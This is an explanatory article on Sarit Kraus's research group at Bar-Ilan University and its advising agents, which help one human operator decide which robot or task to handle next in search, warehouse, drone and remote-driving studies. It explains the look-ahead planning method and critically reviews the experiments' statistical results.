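# Sarit Kraus's advising agents for people who supervise teams of robots

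## Why does one person struggle to supervise many robots, and what did Kraus's group propose?

An advising agent is a program that suggests actions to a person, who makes the decision. Since 2015, Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and various colleagues have built advising agents for people who supervise teams of robots. The robots do most of the work alone, but they break down, get stuck, or find something that a human has to judge. One person, the operator, watches all of them through a computer interface and steps in when needed. With ten robots, the operator has to keep choosing which one to deal with first, and the agent suggests which one to choose.

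In 2015, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues described the first study in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*. It ran partly in simulation and partly on a real office floor at the university, an L-shaped corridor with small and mid-sized offices. They sent ten small wheeled robots called Hamsters to search the floor for green objects, which stood in for victims, flames or weapons. A Hamster is 24 centimetres long, carries a camera and a laser range-finder, and plans its own route, mostly by heading away from the other robots. If its camera or laser stops working, the operator sends it back to base for repair. If it gets stuck, on furniture for instance, the operator has to drive it loose. If it loses its WiFi connection, the operator can mark the spot as a no-entrance zone. Even when a Hamster is working properly, the operator has to classify any green object it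 detects.

Each time, the robot's icon blinks for five seconds, a recorded voice plays in the operator's headset, and the request goes into a log in order of arrival. A trial on the real floor lasted 15 minutes, with 20 objects to find and an average of 0.8 planned malfunctions per robot. If the robots found every object, the operator would receive 28 requests, or about one every half minute. The requests would not arrive at even intervals, and the log does not rank them by urgency.

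Robots have had more trouble than this in real disasters. At the World Trade Center in 2001, each robot got stuck an average of 2.1 times a minute, according to a field report that Rosenfeld and colleagues cite. At that rate, ten robots would need help 21 times a minute, which is more than any one operator could handle.

Kraus came to this problem from research on how software agents deal with people. She is known for work on multi-agent systems, including programs that negotiate with humans. Her group had already built agents that advised drivers on energy-saving climate-control settings and fuel-saving routes, and another that suggested arguments to people in a discussion. The robot work became Ariel Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, and he was the first author of the early papers. Noa Agmon and Oleg Maksimov, also at Bar-Ilan, co-authored those papers, and Amos Azaria, then at Carnegie Mellon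 University, joined them on the 2015 paper.

### How many robots can one person run?

Researchers call the number of robots that one operator can run effectively at once the fan-out. The term and its equation come from two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a conference paper of 2004. Kraus's group describes the equation as the time a robot works effectively after an interaction with the operator, divided by the length of the interaction:

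fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If a robot does a minute of useful work each time the operator attends to it, and each interaction takes ten seconds, the operator has time for six interactions in that minute, so the fan-out is 6. Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A driver has to steer a car nearly all the time it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may need a day of setup and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

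Interaction time depends on the size of the team, so the equation does not give a fixed number for any given robot. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: reviewing all the robots and picking the one that needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first part grows with every robot added, and the second grows as the robots' situations become more varied. Results therefore level off as the team gets bigger, and they can fall if the surplus robots still need attention.

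Activity time also depends on the user. When Olsen and Wood first measured how long a simulated robot could run unattended, their figures were too high because users redirected the robot early when they saw trouble coming, or gave it only short tasks because they did not trust it with long ones. Beginners seem especially prone to intervening early. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels, and the 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the more experienced participants. Each person supervised one robot and could intervene only once per run, so the study did not test fan-out. If the habit carries over to teams, a novice would get a lower fan-out than an expert from the same robots.

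Kraus's group started from measurements that suggested one person can supervise only a small number of robots. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues review these measurements in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (2017), a journal article with the same title as the 2015 paper. A 2009 study by Wang and colleagues put the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, at "somewhere between 4 and 9+ robots", depending on the robots' autonomy and the demands of the environment. Also in 2009, Velagapudi and Scerri had operators run 4, 8 and 12 robots in a simulated urban search, and overall performance dropped when the number rose from 8 to 12.

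Of the three experiments, the one Chien and colleagues ran in 2013 is the most relevant to the later work. Their robots reported their own faults, and an event log helped the operator keep track. People with six robots still did no better than people with three, and some did significantly worse. They also gave too little attention to the urgent and critical tasks. So besides knowing which robots had faults, operators had to decide which faults to handle first, and the log did not do that for them.

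More recent work has mostly stopped looking for a single limit on how many robots one person can supervise. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, write that the limit varies so widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical. In their experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in which one drone vanished partway through. After each clip, they reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload. The rating depended partly on the previous clip. After a small increase in swarm size, people tended to report the usual workload for the new size or less; after a small decrease, they tended to report the usual workload or more. Changes of eight drones or more largely removed this pattern, but accuracy then fell when the swarm grew. The effects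 are modest, and participants only monitored the drones, without having to fix anything. Still, the results suggest that even one person doing one task has no constant limit, since the workload at 12 drones depends on whether there were 10 or 14 just before.

Field trials have gone far beyond the old range. OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of its field trials by Adams and colleagues, which found that one person could supervise 100 robots of mixed types, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a later OFFSET exercise designed to test whether a single operator can command more than 150 vehicles. These operators set objectives for a whole mission rather than freeing ten stuck Hamsters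 one at a time. One person can handle far fewer machines when each needs individual attention. In a 2016 study of demanding control tasks, operators worked effectively with two drones, but even experienced operators had difficulty with three.

The ratio can get very large when robots rarely need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, timed four tasks on a single robot. In the easiest case, the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of human intervention; in the hardest, it ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42. Olsen and Wood's equation gives a fan-out of about 118 and 32 for those times. The study gives a more cautious estimate, that ten such robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, and notes that an average does not show how often several alerts will arrive together. An operator who is idle for most of an hour can still be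 overwhelmed for two minutes, which is when a suggestion about what to do first is most useful.

### Two remedies, and why the group chose the second

The equation gives two ways to raise the fan-out. One is to make the robots more autonomous, so that they work longer between interactions. In the example above, increasing the time each robot runs alone from one minute to two doubles the fan-out to 12. The other is to make better use of the operator's time. Cutting each interaction from ten seconds to five also gives a fan-out of 12.

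Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the second. They assume that the robots may be unreliable and that they cannot change the robots' hardware or software. This assumption partly serves to narrow the problem, but it also has a practical advantage, because an agent that treats the robots as fixed can work with many kinds of robot and does not become obsolete when the robots improve. They also expect humans to keep some functions for the foreseeable future, however good the robots get, including judging the wider implications of a decision and taking ethical responsibility for it.

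Other researchers had already tried to save the operator's time. Some built interfaces that respond to gesture, touch or voice. These mainly speed up entering commands, which Olsen and Wood considered a minor part of the interaction when there are many robots. Wang and colleagues let operators review the robots' video afterwards instead of live, which allowed larger teams but only works for tasks that can wait. Ramchurn and colleagues used software to allocate tasks among six drones for two operators. This significantly reduced the operators' workload but did not always improve the performance of the whole system.

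Kraus's group thought the first of Olsen and Wood's four parts, picking the robot that needs attention, had been neglected. Designers had left that choice to each operator. The group's agent filters the robots' requests for the operator and chooses what to suggest using myopic advice optimization (MYAO), a search that looks only one to three actions ahead.

A second person can also choose which robots need attention. *HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training setup in which two people supervise twelve robots. One works on site, resetting the robots and flagging those that need help, while the other only takes over flagged robots by remote control. A predictive model can also flag robots. The remote operator doesn't have to monitor the robots or choose which to help, but a second person has to be paid.

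The closest earlier system to the group's agent is RoboLeader, which Jessie Chen and colleagues built in 2010 for a simulated search. The operator tells RoboLeader what she wants, and it instructs the individual robots so that she does not need to deal with them directly. Missions generally finished faster with RoboLeader, but even with its help a team of eight robots performed worse than a team of four. Kraus's agent instead advises the operator on which robot and which task to take next, and she deals with each robot herself. This saves less labour than delegation would, but no suggestion affects a robot until the operator carries it out.

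### What the design takes for granted

The agent is for operators who are not robot experts. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of firefighters, who might send robots into a burning building but cannot spend their careers training on them, and whose squads cannot keep a specialist on every shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues do assume that operators have decent technical skills and some basic training. Before each search trial, participants had a one-to-one tutorial and then an untimed test with three robots, in which they had to find two objects and deal with three malfunctions. Most participants in the simulated trials were computer science students, whom Jiang and colleagues might well have classed as intermediates rather than novices.

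The agent also has no data on the person it advises. To be useful from the first minute, it relies on averages from earlier participants. That is a sensible way to start, but novices and experts differed in their timing in the tunnel study, which suggests that an average will fit some operators badly.

The operator can ignore the agent's advice, and in the experiments could also switch the agent off. The work considers a single operator who can give the job full attention, and every task has to be done live. Kraus's group thinks the approach could extend to several operators or to a single robot, but did not test either in this work.

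### The papers in order

The 2015 paper evaluated the agent in search and rescue with 44 operators, who found more objects on average with it than without it. In 2016 the group applied the method to a simulated warehouse, where one worker packs orders while ten robots fetch the shelves. Rosenfeld, in *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising Agents*, a summary of the doctoral thesis from the same year, explains why the warehouse task needed a deeper search. A search-and-rescue operator's actions are fairly independent of one another, but a warehouse worker cannot pack an order before all its items have arrived. The 2017 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* covers both tasks, adds further warehouse experiments, and is the fullest account of the method.

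Two later papers each relaxed one of the early simplifications. Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023), in *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, advised a remote driver who takes control of one self-driving car at a time, for instance on whether to overtake a slow vehicle. Their agent uses data on the individual driver, starting with the score on a short reaction-time test and updating it as the driver acts. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, returned to search and rescue with six simulated drones. The 2015 search agent had learned how a search progresses from simulations in which robots never failed, which Barr and colleagues considered too unrealistic for drones in changing conditions. They instead trained their agent on a small number of recorded human sessions and about a thousand synthetic variations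 on them.

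## How does the agent decide what to advise?

The agent compares the actions open to the operator, estimates how well the task would go after each, and suggests the one with the best estimate. In the 2017 article, Rosenfeld and colleagues build the estimate from these parts:

- The state, s, is everything relevant about the robots and the task at one moment, such as where each robot is, whether it is working, and which orders are waiting.
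- An action, a, is something the operator can do, such as freeing a stuck robot or packing an order. The full set of actions, A, includes doing nothing. A piece of advice is one action from this set.
- The operator model, C(s, a), gives the time the operator needs for action a in state s. Doing nothing takes no time, and an impossible action takes infinite time.
- The transition probability, P(s, a, s′), is the chance that action a turns state s into state s′.
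- The intermediate state, Int, is the situation while the action is under way. When a warehouse worker clears a fallen product from the floor, the robots have to keep away from her, so the team may do worse for a few seconds before it does better.
- The reward model, R(s), estimates how well the task will go from state s. In the warehouse it is the expected number of orders filled per minute. In the search it is the expected time until the next object turns up, so lower is better.
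- The discount factor, γ, is a number above 0 and up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At 1, later rewards count in full.

Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing one action after another when the outcomes are uncertain. In principle, a computer can find the best action for every state of such a model, but here there are far too many states. Ten robots on a grid of 10 by 10 squares have 100^10 possible arrangements (a 1 followed by 20 zeros), not counting flat batteries, breakdowns or waiting orders.

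### Looking k actions ahead

MYAO plans only the operator's next k actions. After those, the calculation leaves the team in whatever state it has reached until the task ends at time T. The value of starting with action a, in state s at time t, is

Value(a, s, t, k) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [ ∫ γ^(z−t) R(Int) dz + max Value(a′, s′, t + C, k − 1) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to. The integral adds up the reward at each moment z while the operator is busy, from t until she finishes at t + C, or until T if that comes first. The last term is the value of the best follow-up action a′, with one fewer action left to plan. When k reaches 0, Value is the reward for staying in the current state until T. The agent calculates Value for each first action and suggests the one with the highest result, or the lowest in the search task. It keeps repeating the calculation from the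 current state, so it uses the later actions in a plan only to judge the first.

In an invented example, ten minutes remain and the team fills 1.0 order a minute. Every action takes one minute, and the rate doesn't change until the action is finished. Action A adds 0.5 to the rate. Action B adds only 0.2, but it makes action C possible, which adds 1.0.

| Plan | Calculation | Orders filled |
|---|---|---|
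| A | 1.0 + 9 × 1.5 | 14.5 |
| B | 1.0 + 9 × 1.2 | 11.8 |
| A, then B | 1.0 + 1.5 + 8 × 1.7 | 16.1 |
| B, then C | 1.0 + 1.2 + 8 × 2.2 | 19.8 |

With k = 1, the agent compares the first two rows and picks A. With k = 2, it picks B because B makes C possible.

The wrong choice matters less than the table suggests, because the agent recalculates after each action. If the operator follows all the advice and can take each action once, the k = 1 agent suggests A, B and C in that order, and the team fills 23.1 orders. The k = 2 agent suggests B, C and A, and the team fills 23.3. A short horizon is a bigger problem when the first step brings no benefit of its own. If B added nothing to the rate, the k = 1 agent would have no reason to suggest it, and the team would never get to C. Unloading one product of a three-product order, for example, brings no benefit by itself.

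The computation needed to look k steps ahead grows in proportion to |A|^k, where |A| is the number of actions the agent can choose from. The warehouse agent has 520 possible pieces of advice. Of these, 480 pair one of 60 items with one of 8 packing stations, 26 tell the worker to pack a particular order, 10 point to a robot waiting for a command, and 4 deal with obstacles. Checking every sequence would take 520 evaluations for k = 1, about 270,000 for k = 2, 141 million for k = 3 and 73 billion for k = 4.

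The agent skips actions that are impossible in the current state, which removes most of this work. Even so, in the 2016 version of the warehouse study, *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration for Efficient Warehouse Operation*, Rosenfeld, Maksimov and colleagues could not run k = 3 in real time on a 12-core PC. For the 2017 article, the group spread the calculation over several threads and cut the time for k = 3 to under a second, but they could not do the same for k = 4.

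In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) call the look-ahead method efficient and practical but note that it scales badly as operators and steps increase. They instead give each robot a priority number, the Whittle index, and assign operators to the robots with the highest numbers. The index is roughly how much an operator's attention to that robot is worth now. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots, and in simulation the index outperformed both one-step and two-step look-ahead.

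No human operators took part in that comparison, though, and the model assumes the robots are independent, which is false when two warehouse robots carry products for the same order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves a related limit. When one person answers questions from several AI agents, no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting.

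In the search task, looking one, two or three actions ahead produced the same advice in more than 95% of the cases Rosenfeld and colleagues examined, so they used k = 1. This may be because one search action rarely makes another possible. They instead attribute it to uncertain future rewards and frequent malfunctions, which favour quick gains. That seems less likely, because the agent's models contain no future malfunctions and hardly discount later rewards, so it is hard to see how either could affect the calculation.

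### Where the reward models come from

The group learned the warehouse reward model from 150 hours of simulation with no human worker, split into sessions of 12.5 minutes. Each session had 26 orders, up to three products falling on the floor and up to three cells closed to robots. In the 2016 description, the simulation unloads shelves and packs orders automatically. The group cut each session into 690 overlapping one-minute segments, recorded the state at the start of each, and counted the orders filled in that minute. They then fitted this formula:

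R = e^−(α0·Restricted + α1·CRestricted + α2·Obstacles + α3·CObstacles) × α4·Orders − α5·Inactive²

The α's are the fitted coefficients, and all six are positive. Orders is the number of orders waiting, so α4·Orders is how many of them the team would fill in the next minute if nothing were in the way. The exponential term reduces that number for every closed cell (Restricted) and every fallen product (Obstacles). Critical ones (CRestricted and CObstacles), which cut a robot off from its destination, have their own coefficients. Each additional obstacle multiplies the number by the same fraction, so if one removes 10%, two remove 19%. The last term subtracts a penalty based on the square of the number of inactive robots, so the penalty for two is four times the penalty for one.

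Taken literally, the formula gives doing nothing a higher score than packing an order, because a packed order leaves the list, which lowers Orders and therefore R. The article does not explain what corrects for this. People packed more orders with the agent than without it, so the working program presumably rewards packing in some way that the formula leaves out.

For the search, the group used what they call a "utopic" environment, a failure-free simulation in which robots never break down and never wait for an operator to classify an object. They ran 150 one-hour sessions in each of two simulated environments, the office floor and an open yard from a computer game. Each session had 40 objects, random obstacles and between one and ten robots. For every second, they recorded the state and the time until the robots found the next object, and fitted

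R = α0 − α1·ln(Active) + α2·Objects² − α3·Objects − α4·Distance − α5·Minimal

Here α0 is a baseline waiting time. More working robots (Active) shorten the wait, but because of the logarithm each extra robot saves less time than the one before, so going from one robot to two saves as much time as going from five to ten. Finding the first few objects (Objects) shortens the expected wait, because it suggests that the robots are in good positions. Later the squared term dominates and lengthens the wait, because the remaining objects are harder to find. Distance is the average distance between robots, and Minimal is the distance between the closest pair. Larger values of either shorten the wait, since robots that are close together search the same ground.

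The model was trained on sessions without failures, but those sessions used different numbers of robots, so its Active term can still be used to estimate roughly how much the team loses when a robot breaks down. The model also assumes that a repaired robot will never fail again, so it overestimates how well the team will do. This error does limited harm because the agent only has to rank the actions correctly.

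In both tasks, the group chose the formula by fitting a curve to each feature separately, combining the curves by addition and multiplication, and keeping the best of more than 100 combinations.

### Timing the operators

To estimate C, the group timed how long 30 computer science students per task spent on each piece of advice from a simple agent. The simple warehouse agent gave advice in order of arrival, and the simple search agent suggested any action that should cut the expected wait by at least five seconds. The group found nothing that predicted how times would differ between people, so it set C to the average time for each action. In the warehouse, the average across all actions was six seconds.

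The students completed every piece of advice, so the group set P to 1 for any possible action and 0 for any impossible one. The agent therefore plans as if the operator will always do what it suggests. Because the students earned half a shekel for each piece of advice they followed, their record shows that people can carry out the advice, but not how often they would choose to without the money. For the warehouse's intermediate states, the group relied on an expert's written description of what happens during each action.

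### A quirk in the 2015 rule

The first search agent, in the 2015 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, used a simpler rule than the Value function. It suggests the action with the lowest score, where

score = γ^C(s, a) × expected R(s′)

R is a waiting time, so lower is better, and multiplying it by γ^C slightly favours slow actions. If higher values of R were better, the same multiplication would make slow actions less attractive, as it should.

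γ favours slower actions only slightly. The group set it to 1 minus the calculation interval divided by the expected length of the task. For a 40-minute search recalculated every second, that is 1 − 1/2,400, or about 0.9996. If a 6-second action and a 30-second action would each leave the team with a 60-second wait for the next object, their scores are 59.85 and 59.25, so the slower action ranks higher by about 0.6 seconds. More importantly, the rule does not otherwise account for the operator's time. A 30-second job that cuts the wait by 10 seconds ranks above a 6-second job that cuts it by 9. The 2017 Value function does penalise slow actions, because it counts the time the team spends waiting for the operator to finish.

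Impossible actions are a bigger problem for the rule as printed. They take infinite time, so γ^C is zero and the score is also zero, the lowest possible. The program will always suggest one of these actions unless it removes them first. The 2017 article describes this filter, and the 2015 agent must have had something similar, since its operators could carry out nearly all its advice.

### How the drone agent learns from people

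The drone search task shows why Barr and colleagues rejected failure-free simulation. The drones scan a simulated town, and image-recognition software flags possible victims with a confidence score. If the score is above a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to check the sighting. If it is between a low threshold and the high one, the drone scans around the spot while the operator has a limited time to look. The operator can change both thresholds, as well as the drones' speed and altitude. Raising the thresholds means fewer false alarms but more missed victims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the operator can handle, so a simulation without an operator can't be used to judge it.

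Kraus's group started with recordings of people doing the task without an agent, and kept those in which the operator found at least one target. From each recording, they measured how long the operator took for each kind of action, how often she approved real targets, and how often she rejected false ones. They then replayed the session in the simulator, starting with her original settings and changing them as she had, at about the same times.

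The program handled alerts in the operator's place, at her average speed and with her error rates. Ten minutes into a session, it sometimes made a random change to the scanning settings or to the difficulty rating of an area. The drones kept flying, so each change affected the rest of the session. Repeating this produced about 1,000 synthetic sessions.

To check the method, the group made six synthetic versions of each of ten other recordings and compared them with the originals at the beginning, middle and end. For six of the ten operators, all six versions were closer to their own recording than to anyone else's. For three more, their own recording was the second closest. A separate clustering test grouped 58 of the 60 versions with their originals. Close matches are unsurprising, since the versions copy most of what the operator did. The tests don't show whether the simulator correctly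 predicts the effects of a change that no real operator made.

The group next gave each state a score. Operators find targets so rarely that the number of finds alone can't separate good states from bad ones, so the group also considered other measures, including the area scanned, the time alerts spend waiting, and the number of alerts compared with what the operator can handle. They tried different weights for combining these measures and trained a model to predict the resulting utility score.

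A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a mean error of 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 22. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, had an error of 1.05. The random forest's error is small relative to the scale, but it could still reverse the order of two actions whose scores are close.

The group tested the ranking directly on eight recordings. For each, they simulated raising both thresholds midway through the session, lowering them, and leaving them alone, and counted the targets found. They then compared the results with the advice of a model trained without that operator's data. Leaving the thresholds alone was best for three operators, and the model correctly suggested handling alerts instead. Raising them was best for the other five, but the model suggested this in only 11% of states. Lowering them was never best, and the model never suggested it. Barr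 and colleagues see this caution as a strength. It may also make the agent slow to suggest a useful change, though an operator needs to see the suggestion only once to act on it.

During a mission, the agent lists the possible actions every few seconds and whenever a new alert arrives. For a threshold, it tries raising and lowering the value by half, one and two times a typical step, then combines the most promising changes across areas. It roughly predicts the state after each action, leaving out the drones' continued scanning because that would take too long to calculate. The random forest scores each predicted state, and the agent shows the operator the three best actions, excluding any with a negative score.

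The agent also ranks malfunction alerts higher, because operators who left them waiting tended to find fewer targets, though that could be because weaker operators are slower at everything. The agent cannot interpret the intelligence messages that arrive during a mission, so the operator has to work out what they imply about where to search.

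## How much did the advice improve results?

Operators did better with an advising agent than without one in every multi-robot trial where Kraus's group compared the two. The gain ranged from 9% more orders in a simulated warehouse to twice as many objects with real robots. The effect on workload is less clear. The group measured it with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt, with an overall score between 0 and 100.

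### Search and rescue

Rosenfeld and colleagues had 44 people each run the search twice, a week apart, once with the agent and once without. Half of them started with the agent, so any benefit from practice was spread equally across both conditions. The objects were in the same places both times, and the robots broke down on the same schedule. Operators earned one shekel (about 25 US cents) for each object they found and nothing for following advice. A simulated search lasted 40 minutes with 40 objects to find, and a search with the real robots lasted 15 minutes with 20.

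In the table, the first number in each pair is the average without the agent, and the second is the average with it.

| | Simulated office | Real office | Simulated yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Objects found | 31.2 → 37.7 | 7 → 14.1 | 30.1 → 34.1 |
| Terrain covered (m²) | 462 → 529 | 305 → 462 | 845 → 1,144 |
| Robots' idle time (seconds) | 1,860 → 1,540 | 3,244 → 2,720 | 1,455 → 1,053 |
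| NASA-TLX workload | 62 → 55 | 62 → 55 | 61 → 57 |

The differences in objects, terrain and idle time are all statistically significant (p < 0.05), which means that differences this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the agent had no effect. For objects found, p was below 0.001 in all three settings. The groups were small, but 40 of the 44 operators found more objects with the agent. If each operator had been equally likely to do better with it or without it, the chance of such a lopsided split would be about one in a hundred million.

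In the 2015 paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues reported an average of 16.7% more objects with the advice. This figure seems to leave out the real robots, since it is close to the average of the gains in the two simulations (21% and 13%).

Shorter idle times explain only a small part of the gain. The idle times in the real office are longer than the 15-minute trial, so they must be totals for all ten robots. If so, the robots were idle for 36% of their combined time without the agent and 30% with it. That gave them only 9% more working time, but the operators found twice as many objects. In the simulated office, working time rose by about 1% and the number of objects found rose by 21%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better use of the working time. The agent could tell the operator to spread the robots out or drive one to a better position, which no robot would request.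 The robots covered a larger area with the agent, which suggests that this advice helped.

Rosenfeld and colleagues think the gain was much larger with real robots because operators felt more pressure, which gave the agent more opportunity to help. Some participants said they were afraid of damaging the robots. Operators of real robots also reported the same average workload after 15 minutes as those in the simulated office did after 40.

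The gain may simply have been larger with real robots because people had more room to improve. In the simulated office, they found 78% of the objects without any help, so even a perfect agent could have raised their score by only 28%. With real robots, they found 35% without help, so their score could nearly have tripled. The real trial was also busier, with up to one request every 32 seconds, compared with one every 44 seconds in the simulated office, and its operators were university researchers and staff rather than computer science students. Because of these differences, the trials can't show how much of the larger gain came from the robots being real.

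The evidence for a lower workload is much weaker than the evidence for the gain in objects found. In both versions of the office, the seven-point drop in workload reached only p < 0.1, which misses the usual threshold, and the four-point drop in the yard was not significant. Participants also knew when they had the agent, which may have affected their ratings. Still, reported workload fell in all three settings, so the agent may well have made the work feel easier.

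All of these trials used the agent that looks one action ahead, because in this task looking further hardly ever changed the advice.

### The warehouse

Looking further ahead mattered more in the warehouse, where the one-step and two-step agents gave the same advice only about 80% of the time. The group ran three comparisons there, each with ten simulated robots.

| Comparison | People | Orders packed | NASA-TLX workload |
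|---|---|---|---|
| No agent → one-step agent | 15 and 15 | 22 → 24 | 50 → 55 |
| One-step → two-step agent | 15 and 15 | 23.8 → 25 | 55 → 53 |
| Two-step → three-step agent | 30, each using both | 18.4 → 21.2 | 47 → 48 |

In the first two comparisons, computer science students had 12.5 minutes to pack up to 26 orders while dealing with nine malfunctions. They entered product codes from a sheet and copied a delivery code into a spreadsheet to stand in for scanning. In early tests, people did significantly better on their second try, so the group had everyone do the task twice, a week apart, and discarded the results of the first session.

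In the first comparison, all 30 students practised without an agent, and half of them had the one-step agent in the second session. In the second comparison, 30 new students used one agent in the first session and the other in the second. Only the second session counted, so this was also a comparison between two groups of 15, each of which had practised with the agent the other group was tested with. The one-step agent's averages were close, at 24 in the first comparison and 23.8 in the second.

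The gains look small because these scores are near the maximum of 26. Students without an agent left four orders unpacked, those with the one-step agent left about two, and those with the two-step agent left one. The gains are only 9% and 5%, but each roughly halved the number of unpacked orders. The highest achievable score may even have been below 26, because orders kept arriving throughout the session and the last ones may have come too late to pack. Even a better agent could therefore hardly have scored higher than the two-step one.

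To compare the two-step and three-step agents, the group recruited 30 undergraduates from fields ranging from the humanities to the life sciences, because it could not find any more computer science students at its university. It also changed the sequence of orders and malfunctions, because the two agents had given the same advice more than 90% of the time on the old one. On the new sequence, they agreed less than 85% of the time.

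The new students' scores varied far more than the computer science students' scores, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 3.7 orders, compared with 0.4 to 1.3. The researchers therefore compared each person's scores with that same person's other scores, and counted both sessions.

The two-step agent averaged 25 in one comparison and 18.4 in the next because the people, the orders and the counting rule had all changed, so the figures can't be put on one scale from no agent to three steps. The gain of 2.8 orders also comes from a sequence the group chose because the agents disagreed on it more often. That is a reasonable way to look for a difference, but the gain could be smaller on an ordinary day's orders. The group did not test these students without an agent, so there is no direct evidence that advice helped people outside computer science in the warehouse.

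The differences in orders packed were significant in all three comparisons, but none of the differences in workload were. In the first comparison, the average workload was five points higher with the agent, the opposite of the search result.

### Drones

Barr and colleagues recruited 40 people in two batches. Most worked in the technology industry or studied computer science, and all had some video game experience. The first batch supplied recordings for training the agent, and the second tested it. The second batch seems to have had about 20 people, since one scenario produced ten recordings without the agent.

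Each person in the second batch flew six simulated drones in four 20-minute missions, each with 18 to 20 targets. Half of the people used the agent only in the first two missions, and the other half only in the last two.

With the agent, operators found 20% more targets (p = 0.04) and the drones scanned 26.2% more of the search area (p = 0.002). Operators changed the scanning settings or an area's difficulty rating an average of 6.75 times with the agent and 2.25 times without it, which may be one reason the drones covered more ground.

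Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted and so halve the p-value when the result goes that way. A two-sided test would give about 0.08 for targets, above the usual threshold, and 0.004 for area. A one-sided test makes sense when an effect in the other direction wouldn't matter, but here it would, because an agent that adds messages to a busy screen could easily make operators perform worse. So the evidence that operators searched a larger area is strong, but the evidence that they found more targets, which was the purpose of the mission, is borderline.

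Average workload was 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Barr and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the agent does not substantially change the mental demands on operators. But a small trial with widely varying ratings can easily miss a real difference.

Suppose 20 people took part and each person's workload change between conditions was recorded, with a standard deviation of 15 points across those changes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from a drop of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. A change of 6 points could matter to someone doing the job all day. To show that workload stayed about the same, the group would need to decide in advance how large a change would matter and find that the whole interval lies within that limit.

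### Remote driving

Trabelsi and colleagues got the clearest workload result in this line of research from the remote-driving agent, but it advised on one vehicle at a time. Twenty-two people, most of them computer science students, each completed 12 short simulated driving tasks using the arrow keys, six with advice and six without. Half the tasks involved overtaking a slow vehicle on a highway, and half involved traffic lights that turned red as the car approached.

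At the traffic lights, drivers ran 4 red lights in total with advice and 18 without, an average of 0.18 and 0.82 per driver (p = 0.005). They also braked for longer with advice, 4.42 seconds compared with 3.53. Trabelsi and colleagues interpret the longer braking as caution but acknowledge that it could mean poorer planning.

Overtaking improved less. There were 15 collisions in each set of 66 tasks, with and without advice. Drivers braked for slightly less time with advice (3.23 seconds compared with 3.75), which the researchers this time count as a possible sign of better planning. Three raters watched videos of the manoeuvres with the advice symbols removed and rated the advised ones as more efficient (5.12 compared with 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, p = 0.036). They also rated them slightly safer, but that difference was not significant.

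Average workload fell from 47.55 to 40.77 (p = 0.014), and ratings for effort, frustration and mental demand were significantly lower. One limitation is that participants had practised overtaking only with advice on the screen, so overtaking without it was less familiar. The study suggests that advice can help with a single difficult decision, but does not show whether it can help someone divide their attention among several vehicles.

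### Was it the advice or the filtering?

The search agent reduced a stream of requests to a single suggestion and tried to make that suggestion a good one. The group compared it only with the unranked request log, not with random or deliberately poor advice, so the results can't separate the benefit of good choices from the benefit of having one clear thing to do next. Results from the simple agent in the training sessions can't separate them either, because the group paid people to follow its advice.

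The warehouse trials give better evidence on whether the quality of the advice mattered. The one-step and two-step agents used the same display and gave almost the same number of suggestions, about 56 per session. Students packed more orders with the two-step agent, so the quality of the advice must have made some difference. This comparison doesn't show how much of the one-step agent's advantage over no agent came from filtering.

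Lewis, Chien and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested filtering more directly. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* describes two experiments in which people searched for victims with simulated robots that could report their own failures. Thirty people completed each experiment, and each person tried all three conditions.

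The first experiment used six robots and compared no alarms, a panel showing every alarm, and alarms shown one at a time in order of arrival. People noticed failures sooner with the full panel than with no alarms, but they found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

The second experiment used eight robots and added a condition in which the system showed only the failure that would take the least time to fix. In queueing theory, this order provably completes the most jobs. People still found no more victims than with the full panel or with alarms in order of arrival (p = 0.90). The conditions differed mainly in the kinds of mistakes people made. With the full panel, people overlooked an average of 15 victims that had appeared on a robot's camera, compared with 13 when the quickest repair came first and 11 when alarms came in order of arrival. But alarms in order of arrival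 led to the most false reports.

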